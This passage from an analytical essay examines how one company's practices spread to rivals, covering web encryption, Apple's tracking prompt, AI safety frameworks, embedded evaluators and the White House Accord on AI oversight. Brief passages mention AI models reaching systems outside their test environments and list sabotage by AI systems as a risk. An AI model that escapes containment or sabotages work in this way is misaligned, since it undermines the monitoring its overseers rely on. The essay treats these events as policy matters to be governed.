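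Website owners paid these costs, but much of the benefit went to their visitors. Suppose encryption is worth $50 a year to the owner of a small site and $500 to its visitors. If a certificate costs $178 a year, the owner won't buy it, even though encryption would bring the owner and visitors a combined net benefit of $372. If the certificate is free and installs automatically, the owner will use it. A browser warning on unencrypted sites can have the same effect. If the warning would cost the owner $200 a year in lost business, encryption is worth $250 to the owner, so even the $178 certificate is worth buying.

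In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a new certificate authority, began issuing free certificates automatically. Google's Chrome and other browsers started putting warnings on unencrypted pages, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled all of them "Not secure". By 2019, between 72 and 95 per cent of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS.

Several organisations share the credit for this. Let's Encrypt began as two separate projects, one at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and one shared by the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The groups merged their work in 2013 and set up a non-profit organisation to run it. The EFF noted at the launch that Cisco and Akamai supported it. IdenTrust, an established certificate authority, vouched for its certificates so that existing browsers would accept them. The organisation spent only about $3 million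 in 2018.

Web encryption was also growing without Let's Encrypt. In November 2014, The Intercept (2014) reported that the New York Times had challenged other news sites to switch to HTTPS by the end of 2015. By August 2016, 45.5 per cent of page loads in Firefox used HTTPS, according to Linux.com's *Let's Encrypt*. In July 2016, Let's Encrypt's share of the certificate market among the million most popular sites had been 2 per cent.

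Let's Encrypt contributed more to web encryption when measured by websites than by visits. In January 2019 its certificates covered 58 per cent of the domain names that used HTTPS, but they secured only 3.6 per cent of new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version, because most traffic goes to big sites, which mostly bought certificates elsewhere. Among sites that had stayed in the top million since 2015 and now used Let's Encrypt, three quarters had already used another certificate authority. The big sites would probably have encrypted their pages anyway, but millions of small ones may have done so only because the certificates were free.

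Many owners of small sites never had to decide whether to use encryption. About 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some, such as Squarespace and Wix, turned on encryption for all their customers. One network hosted nearly 34 million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates.

Commercial certificate authorities didn't cut their prices to match Let's Encrypt, which is free. The five largest charged the same in 2019 as in 2015 or slightly more, with an average of about $185. Let's Encrypt changed what websites did even though its competitors kept their prices up, because one free supplier was enough for everybody. This is close to the best-shot rule from the section on negligible contributions.

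Each switch to encryption also made further switches easier, which makes this a case of strategic complements. Encrypted sites couldn't embed unencrypted content, so when an advertising network switched, the sites that used it could switch more easily too. Browsers could usefully warn people about unencrypted pages only once such pages were fairly unusual. If more than half of all pages had carried a warning in 2015, people would soon have learned to ignore it.

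### Two attempts to turn off tracking

Microsoft and Apple both tried to stop advertisers from tracking people who hadn't agreed to it. Microsoft failed because it could only ask advertisers to stop, whereas Apple could withhold the data.

Do Not Track was a signal that a browser sent with its requests for web pages, asking the recipient not to track the user across the internet, though the recipient could ignore it. In February 2012, at a White House event, the Digital Advertising Alliance agreed that its members would honour the signal as long as no browser sent it by default, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*. On 31 May Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. A Microsoft vice-president wrote that customers should have an experience that was "private by default", eWeek also reported.

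The Digital Advertising Alliance (2012), to which Microsoft belonged, objected the same day. In October the board of another trade body, which included people from Intel and AT&T, sent a protest to Microsoft's chief executive (Prince, 2012, in *Microsoft IE 10 Do Not Track Default Setting Assailed by Advertisers*). The alliance, which represented 5,000 major advertisers according to SiliconANGLE's *Advertisers Shatter Microsoft’s ‘Do Not Track’ Plans* (2012), then told its members that they need not honour an automatic signal. The organisations that enforced the industry's rules said they wouldn't punish anyone for ignoring it, according to MediaPost's *Self-Reg Group Allows Web Companies To Reject IE10 Do-Not-Track Requests*.

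The advertisers' stated reason was that a default expressed the browser maker's choice, not the user's (Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track*). This reason served their interests, but it has some merit, because people rarely change defaults and so the signal no longer showed what a particular user wanted.

Microsoft's default may even have done harm. Suppose one Internet Explorer user in ten would have switched the signal on. Under the February agreement, advertisers would have stopped tracking that user. Once all ten sent the signal, advertisers couldn't tell who had meant it and felt free to ignore all of them. But the agreement was voluntary, so advertisers might not have kept it if many people had used the setting. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015.

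In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to get the user's permission before reading an iPhone's advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Previously, apps could read it unless the user had found the setting that prevented this. Under the new policy, called App Tracking Transparency, apps had to ask through a standard prompt, and Apple's software withheld the identifier unless the user agreed.

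In *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) analysed billions of advertisements in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of advertisements on iPhones and iPads that went to trackable users fell from 73 per cent before the change to 18 per cent after it. Advertisers paid 51 per cent more to reach a trackable user. At that premium, the fall in tracking would reduce the average price of an advertisement by about a fifth, which is close to the 21 per cent that Kraft and colleagues estimated publishers lost in advertising revenue from Apple users.

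The share fell so far partly because advertisers can track a user only if the user is an adult, has not blocked all requests in the phone's settings, is asked by the app, and says yes. If 90 per cent of users were adults, 70 per cent of those allowed requests, apps asked 60 per cent of that group and 48 per cent of those asked agreed, advertisers could track only 18 per cent of users. Tracking can therefore be rare even when a high share of the people asked agree. In data from a marketing company, published about three years after the launch, 51 per cent of people who saw the prompt in a game agreed (App Developer Magazine's *ATT user opt in insights from AppsFlyer*).

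The evidence that the firm itself made a difference is better here than in the other cases. Apple changed the rule everywhere at once, and tracking dropped when it did. European law had required consent for some kinds of data use since 2018, but Kraft and colleagues note that authorities often enforce such laws much later, if at all. Without Apple's change, most iPhone users would probably have remained trackable for years.

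The companies that lost money from Apple’s App Tracking Transparency (ATT) had opposed it. Meta was among those that predicted it would harm the app business, according to *Did Apple’s App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2024). Digiday’s *Two years into Apple’s ATT, ad-tech still sees growth despite slowdowns* put social networks’ losses over two years in the billions of dollars.

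Some publishers found other ways to track people. In one study that Kraft and colleagues cite, the share of British apps that could read the identifier fell from 50.8 to 24.7 per cent, but many could still collect enough details about a device to recognise it. This is called *fingerprinting*, and Apple forbids it. Apple still lets a publisher track people across all the apps that publisher owns, which favours companies with many apps.

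Competition authorities objected to the way Apple used its position. Germany's Bundeskartellamt took the preliminary view in 2025 that Apple might be favouring itself. France has fined Apple €150 million over the system and Italy €98.6 million, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. In August 2026 Apple accepted binding commitments in Germany, which it will apply in almost all of the European Union for seven years. It must make the prompt neutral, and will remove the warning symbol and the word "tracking", according to PPC Land (2026). Users will probably see longer and more complicated requests (Dachwitz, 2026, *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*).

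The German advertising association ZAW (2026) welcomed the finding that Apple had favoured its own advertising business in the rules it imposed on other companies, and pointed out that those companies could now seek damages. Apple replied that its original prompt was clear and that Germany's data protection authorities agreed. Both may be right, since a rule can protect users and also help the company that wrote it. A firm powerful enough to impose a safeguard on others may need to show that it follows the same rule.

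### What helped a practice to spread

Four conditions help to explain these outcomes. The entries below are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Case | Control of a point others must pass through | Low cost to adopters | Benefits grow with adoption | Later backing by law or government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tesla's plug** | Yes, the largest fast-charging network | Yes | Yes | Some |
| **Volvo's belt** | No | Fairly low | Hardly | Yes, decisive for use |
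| **Web encryption** | Yes, browsers and hosting companies | Yes | Yes | Little |
| **Apple's prompt** | Yes, the phone's software | No | No | No, regulators limited it |
| **Do Not Track** | No | No | No | No |

Control over something other firms need seems to matter most. Apple's prompt cost publishers a fifth of their advertising revenue from Apple users, but it still worked because they couldn't get the identifier any other way. Once Volvo had opened its patent, it controlled nothing its rivals needed, and its belt spread slowly until laws required it. Microsoft made one of the main browsers, but the decision to track users was made on advertisers' computers, outside Microsoft's control.

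A low cost does most to encourage adoption when the adopter gets little of the benefit. Few website owners would have paid $178 a year for a certificate to protect their visitors, but they had no reason to refuse a free one that their hosting company installed. Volvo's free patent spared rivals a licence fee for the seat belt, but they still had to buy the parts, fit them and persuade sceptical customers.

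Benefits that grow with adoption can also keep a practice from starting. Aas and colleagues describe DANE, an earlier scheme for verifying websites, published in 2012. Websites and browsers each had no reason to adopt it until the other did, and by 2019 almost no websites used it and no major browser supported it. This is the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, and better technology alone would not have fixed it. Let's Encrypt avoided the problem by issuing ordinary certificates that existing browsers already accepted. Tesla avoided it by building a large network before inviting anyone else to join.

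Five cases are too few to work out how much each condition contributes. Do Not Track lacked all four, so the absence of any one of them could explain its failure. But Apple's success suggests that a practice can succeed without being cheap for those who adopt it.

### The attempts nobody remembers

Volvo's seat belt and Tesla's charging plug are well known because they spread. If a hundred companies had tried something similar and 96 had failed, we would probably still be discussing the other four. Those four successes could also have come from only eight attempts, in which case one company's example would look far more powerful. These cases therefore show that a single firm can change an industry's practice, but we can't infer from them how often that happens.

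Web encryption provides a few examples of the less successful efforts missing from these cases. Like DANE, Sovereign Keys and MonkeySphere were schemes for free verification that never caught on. Another certificate authority, StartCom, had given away certificates for non-commercial use since 2011 but charged for cancelling them, which became a problem when a serious security flaw forced many sites to cancel theirs. Few people outside the field have heard of these efforts, which appear in the history of Let's Encrypt because its founders wanted to explain why their own project had done better.

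Much of the evidence about these cases also comes from the organizations that succeeded. Volvo's account of its seat belt, Tesla's count of its chargers and the founders' analysis of Let's Encrypt are all useful, but none comes from a neutral observer. Aas and colleagues deserve some credit for publishing figures that make Let's Encrypt's share of web traffic look small.

A fairer test would start with a list of attempts chosen without regard to how they turned out. For example, a researcher could list every safety feature that a carmaker introduced voluntarily between 1955 and 1965 and count how many became common within ten years without a law. The researcher could then calculate a success rate and check whether the conditions in the table were just as common among the failures.

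### Settling on a standard or overcoming a conflict

The argument about AI concerns harms that persist because each firm gains by contributing to them. A success in another industry is direct evidence against it only if firms there had a similar reason to resist the change. One test is whether a firm would gain by returning to the old practice while everyone else kept to the new one.

A carmaker that went back to CCS while the rest of North America used Tesla's plug would only inconvenience its own customers. Carmakers had disagreed about which plug to use, but they all benefited from sharing one, like the two friends choosing a coffee shop in the first section. Tesla's success therefore shows that a firm can move an industry from one equilibrium to another, but not that it can get its rivals to act against their interests.

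At least while buyers cared little about seat belts, a carmaker could save money by leaving them out, so securing the practice required a law. This fits the argument's conclusion that governments have to deal with such problems, although Volvo made the government's job easier by letting other carmakers use its design for free.

Web encryption is an intermediate case. Website owners used to save money by going without it, which left their visitors' connections unprotected. Free certificates and browser warnings removed most of the reason to do so. Encryption became the better choice for owners too, so nobody had to persuade them to make a sacrifice. An AI developer that makes a safeguard cheap enough could change its rivals' incentives in the same way.

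Apple's tracking prompt is the clearest case of one company overcoming a conflict of interest. Any publisher would still earn more by tracking people without asking, whatever other publishers did. Publishers as a group had also been better off under the old rule, so they were in something like the deadlock described earlier and would not have agreed to the change. Apple made the decision for them, which required it to give up little and may have benefited it, since its own advertising business competed with theirs.

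But Apple imposed its rule only on companies that depended on its phones. Google, its main rival in phone software, had a similar advertising identifier on Android, which Apple could not withhold. An AI developer can likewise set terms for businesses that build products on its model, but it cannot impose terms on another developer, which can train and sell a model without the first developer's permission.

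## AI developers whose practices spread to rivals

AI developers sometimes copy each other's safety practices, though they cannot order each other to adopt them. The best-documented example is the safety framework, the first of which was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. By Williams and Freund's count, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

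### How safety frameworks spread

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. Anthropic takes some credit for this. It had also hoped such policies would become voluntary standards or the basis for laws.

Others also urged developers to adopt such policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and was then called ARC Evals, published its own case for them in the same month as Anthropic. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit of February 2025.

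The summit deadlines probably explain the timing of most of the later adopters better than Anthropic's example does. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, when Anthropic's policy had already been public for 17 months.

Governments needed something to ask companies for, and by the time of the Seoul summit three leading developers had shown that a company could publish a safety framework and keep competing. Without Anthropic, it might have been months before any company adopted METR's proposal, and the companies in Seoul might have promised something vaguer. Any figure would be very uncertain, but Anthropic plausibly brought frameworks forward by some months and shaped their contents, while governments made them common.

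The laws go further than the summit commitments because a developer can't withdraw from a law. California's law, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. One company's voluntary practice gave legislators something feasible to require, as Volvo's seat belt did.

### Whether the safeguards spread too

A few employees can write a framework in a few months, but the safeguards it promises can take far more resources. To meet its own standard against chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate models that check what users type and what Claude answers and block dangerous content. In January 2025 its researchers reported that one version added about 24 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model. They later sharply reduced the extra computing power required.

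Anthropic says that "some companies" have introduced similar classifiers, a weaker claim than the one it makes about frameworks. OpenAI is one of these companies. In July 2025 it released an agent that it chose to treat as highly capable in biology, and its framework therefore called for stronger safeguards. The framework led to an expensive precaution in this case, although OpenAI also had its own reasons to avoid helping someone make a weapon.

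Among other developers, written frameworks have spread further than the practices they describe. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI has a framework, yet it fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers, so Anthropic isn't the only possible source of good practice.

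Anthropic says its policy also led it to develop important safeguards faster, because the policy made them a condition of launching a model. The company would have had this benefit even if no other developer had copied the policy.

### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for his theory of why rivals copy a practice that nobody forces on them. If Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, X, and a few job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once several candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

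The theory implies that a rival will copy a practice only if doing so costs less than losing the researchers who want it. If a rival loses 20 researchers a year because it lacks the practice, and values each of them at $2 million, it gains by copying the practice for less than $40 million a year. Publishing a framework costs much less than that, but delaying a major model by several months could cost much more. The rival also needs to copy only as much of the practice as candidates can see. If they can't tell a thorough version from a cheap one, the cheap one will stop the losses.

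Some evidence suggests that staff and customers care. By late July 2026, 330 people from OpenAI and 191 from Google had signed the statement on pacing AI development, so Anthropic's rivals also employ many people who worry about the speed of AI. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's app topped Apple's download chart in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. Neither fact shows that a rival changed its behaviour to win those people back.

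Amodei's evidence is hard to check because he doesn't say which companies changed or what they copied. He also has an interest in the theory, which gives his company a reason to exist and to seek the lead. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic reduces the overall risk only if its example lowers the risk by more than this acceleration raises it. If its example lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, but the faster race it helped cause raised it by two, the world would be worse off even if rivals had copied every one of its safeguards. Amodei believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but he offers no estimate of either effect.

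### Safety practice and safety branding

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its interests. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

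According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety supported the accusation by charging that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they would be unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

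The statement accuses Anthropic of courting much the same people who, in Amodei's account, drive the race to the top. He thinks they reward good practice, while the signatories think they reward a reputation for it. Both could be right, since a job candidate can rarely inspect a company's safeguards before accepting an offer. A better test is whether a company keeps a practice once it becomes burdensome. By that test, dropping the pause commitment counts against Anthropic, though delaying a training run in November counts somewhat in its favour.

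Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf thinks regulators should set the rules, and that letting the industry design its own oversight is a mistake even if its leaders mean well.

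Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who signed the statement, told Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, the companies had more influence over the race than the structural risk argument implies, although he is talking about what they could have done together.

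### Embedded evaluators

The newest practice to spread is embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to it in September 2026 and called on governments to require it of other frontier developers. He compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

Earlier evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like those in the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company before the public uses it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which evaluators can't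 judge by testing the model alone.

Altman promised the same access on 12 September. Anthropic gave it to a METR team in October, and OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November. Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements differ considerably.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessors** | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce; Apollo has a team of six for four months |
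| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Some internal resources, depending on the assessment |
| **Publication** | METR publishes its findings, but Anthropic can require some sensitive details to be removed | Apollo publishes two reports, but OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed |

The terms for METR come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

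OpenAI's assessors also face restrictions on publishing what they learn from conversations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also publicly describe the limits of its work, a right it calls essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

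Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The incentives of recruitment would lead a rival to do roughly this, copying the visible part of a practice and skimping on the rest. But the critics noticed the difference, and they could measure OpenAI against a specific promise because Altman had matched Anthropic's.

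### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between Altman's promise and OpenAI's pilot, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
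- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

In early December the companies agreed to deadlines of 31 December for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls. But the promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

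Anthropic's pledge may have influenced the accord, which came less than three weeks later and includes a weaker form of outside scrutiny. But the accord also had other causes, including disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

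The Hugging Face incident complicates this account most. It helped prompt Amodei's September essay, but it also gave OpenAI an obvious reason to accept more scrutiny, because the agents were OpenAI's. When one event leads two companies to do the same thing, the first to act may appear to have influenced the other, even if the other would have acted anyway.

Outside testing was also becoming normal before the summer. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test their models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. Anthropic added the idea that assessors should have nearly the same access as staff.

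The best evidence that Anthropic's pledge made a difference is Altman's explicit promise to match it. However, OpenAI attributed its November pilot to the accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, didn't mention Altman's promise. Anthropic probably led OpenAI to promise more, and sooner, than it would have otherwise. Anthropic's effect on what OpenAI has done is less clear, and its effect on the other four signatories is mostly guesswork.

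Karpf doubts that such assessors can stay independent without a government behind them. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that assessors who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply to join them, while assessors who earn the same will depend on people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which failed to expose the energy company's fraud.

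The companies have taken some precautions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy that also helps businesses deploy AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Karpf's objection applies more strongly to a business partner like Accenture than to a non-profit like METR.

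### A standard that rivals wanted

Rivals more fully adopted another of Anthropic's ideas, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic published this open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, such as calendars, databases and company files, in November 2024. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google in April. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

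A common protocol appeals commercially because it reduces duplicate work. If six developers each need their own connection to 500 tools, somebody has to write 3,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each developer and each tool adds support once, for a total of 506 implementations. A developer that refused to adopt it would offer its customers fewer tools without saving anything.

OpenAI took four months to support MCP and three months to publish a safety framework, so the speed of adoption is a poor guide to which practice took hold. The difference is whether a company would gain by following the practice badly. Customers complain at once when a poor MCP connection doesn't work, whereas a weak safeguard may go unnoticed for years and costs less in the meantime. Tesla's plug, like MCP, was a standard that rivals had their own reasons to adopt.

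MCP also bears on the claim that one developer's technical choices have a negligible effect on structural risk. A shared way of connecting agents to business software makes it cheaper for companies to hand work to AI, which is how gradual disempowerment would proceed. Anthropic may have sped this up a little by releasing MCP. It probably didn't change the direction, because developers were already building their own ways to connect models to tools and had good reasons to agree on one.

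### How ChatGPT started a race

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the clearest case of one company changing its rivals' behaviour. The New York Times reported the following month that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 it reported that Google planned to speed up its reviews of new AI products and to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing them. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine a day later.

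ChatGPT contained little technology that OpenAI's rivals lacked, and OpenAI had already sold developers access to similar models. But its release showed rivals how many people wanted a chatbot, much as the country in Brandt's account proves to others that emissions cuts are cheap. Investors and managers elsewhere concluded that competing products were worth backing.

Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and publicly available ones had narrowed. The wait may have delayed the race by a few months, but this was a weakest-link problem, since any of several other companies could start it.

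Another developer would probably have launched a popular chatbot before long, so OpenAI may only have started the race some months early. Still, the episode is evidence against the assumption that rivals carry on as before. It also suggests that a developer can more easily push its rivals toward harmful practices than beneficial ones, since Google gave up potential revenue by staying cautious and could hope to earn more by following OpenAI.

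### When weaker promises spread

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy will lead other companies to weaken their commitments, especially on pausing, without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and if Anthropic now says that some of its old commitments are unrealistic, others may use this as an excuse to lower theirs.

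Weaker commitments had begun to spread before then. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind presented its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and in April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These changes may reflect shared commercial pressure as much as imitation. By 2026 Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, so blaming it for every later weak commitment would be unfair.

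In its revised policy, Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can match them at similar cost. If every developer made and kept this promise, a single company that found a better, affordable safeguard would raise the standard for all of them. But the promise would have no effect if they all waited for someone else to adopt a better safeguard first.

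Standards can also loosen across companies, as they did for military use. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. Each reversal made it harder for the remaining companies to treat a ban as normal, although governments' growing demand for AI could explain all four reversals.

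### Which risks these practices address

The safeguards that have spread mostly concern misuse and loss of control. Anthropic's framework covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of AI research. The White House Accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. OpenAI's embedded assessors are looking at alignment, safeguards and monitoring. People could lose their jobs, their influence over employers or their trust in the courts without any of these controls detecting a fault.

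Races are a partial exception. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. If these evaluators gave developers the confidence in each other that a stag hunt requires, they could reduce a structural risk even though their daily work concerns particular models. For now this is only a possibility, because the developers have not agreed on a common pace to verify.

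Some developers have considered how AI affects what people believe, which matters for culture and institutions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold to its framework for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its own framework tracks in April and left it to other policies. DeepMind's threshold is mainly about misuse. It would not apply to an honest, well-behaved agent that gradually took over a company's decisions, and rivals have had no limit on that to copy.

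## What one developer can do to bring about collective action

Rivals have little reason to copy a precaution that costs them money and that nobody outside the company can see. To get them to adopt it, a developer has to change what they stand to gain or what they expect of one another. Step 4 of the argument doesn't account for this influence. Its conclusion, "this risk is outside our safety work", follows from "we cannot fix this risk alone" only if nothing the developer does could make joint action more likely.

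### Promising to be careful if rivals are

Rivals can take advantage of an unconditional promise. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, firm B goes fast even if it fully trusts firm A's promise to be careful. A can give B a reason to be careful by promising to be careful only as long as B is. B still gets 3 by being careful, but going fast now brings it 1 instead of 4, because A will go fast too.

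A has to notice what B is doing in time to respond. If A notices with probability *q*, going fast is worth 4 − 3*q* to B on average, which is less than 3 when *q* is above one third. Verification can therefore be quite poor and still work, unless B would gain much more by racing in secret. If B would get 10 by racing unnoticed, *q* has to be above 78 per cent. Verification doesn't help in a deadlock, where B would rather race anyway.

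In *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI that designs its own successors, Anthropic offered to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also promised to help build the verification systems a pause would need. According to a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, these systems would have to show that developers worldwide had really stopped and that nobody was using the slowdown to get ahead in secret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control.

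Until verification systems exist, Anthropic's offer doesn't require it to do anything. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, accused the company of promoting an option it doesn't plan to take, with its stock market listing in mind (Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*). Anthropic could answer him by paying for the verification, since a company that was bluffing would not want the condition for its offer to be met.

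### Binding only when enough firms sign

If every developer promises to act once the others have acted, they can all keep their promises by doing nothing. An *assurance contract* avoids this by requiring its signatories to act only once enough parties have signed. The Paris climate agreement had a clause of this kind, and took effect only after 55 parties with at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions had joined.

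Suppose each of six AI developers can adopt a safeguard. Adopting it takes 5 points from that developer and gives all six, including that developer, 2 points each. A developer that adopts it alone loses 3 points. If all six adopt it, each gains 7. But each is 3 points better off not adopting it, whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose there is a contract that binds its signatories once four have signed. The table shows one developer's payoff, assuming that only developers bound by the contract adopt the safeguard.

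| Number of other firms that sign | This firm signs | This firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **0, 1 or 2** | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 |
| **4** | 5 | 8 |
| **5** | 7 | 10 |

A signatory can no longer end up as the only careful firm. If three others have signed, a fourth firm that signs brings the contract into force and earns 3 points. Four signatures are therefore an equilibrium. The two firms that don't sign get 8 points each, so the firms may spend a long time arguing over who has to sign.

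The contract can also fail because nobody expects it to succeed. If no other firm signs, one signature changes nothing, so a firm has no particular reason to sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called a *dominant* assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a small bonus to everyone who signed if too few others do. With a bonus of half a point, signing is better than staying out whenever fewer than four others sign, so the contract should get its four signatures and the organiser should never have to pay.

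Raising the threshold to six would end the free riding, since each firm would then choose between 7 points and nothing. But it would give every firm a veto, and a single developer with deadlock preferences would use it. With a threshold of four, the agreement can take effect even if two such developers refuse to join. To bring in all six, somebody would have to lower the payoff from staying out by more than 3 points, for example by persuading large customers to buy only from signatories.

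### Anthropic's clauses about its competitors

Anthropic has never signed a contract like this, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has always contained conditions about other developers. The table lists the main ones, taken from version 3.0 of the policy and from Williams and Freund's account of earlier versions. In version 3.0, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

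| Clause | When it applies | What Anthropic may or must do | Effect on a rival's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escape clause, 2023** | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions | Very little, since an ordinary rival can race while Anthropic waits |
| **Escape clause, 2024** | A rival is about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must press the US government to act | A rival gains less by racing, because Anthropic need not wait |
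| **Lead clause, 2026** | Anthropic alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | Must delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead | Followers can afford more care, or can use the time to catch up |
| **Strong-rivals clause, 2026** | All rivals with such models can make a strong case for safety | Must match them, delaying if necessary | Careful rivals need not fear that Anthropic will undercut them |
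| **Matching clause, 2026** | A rival has a clearly better safeguard that costs Anthropic no more | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | A rival's improvement spreads, but wins it fewer customers |

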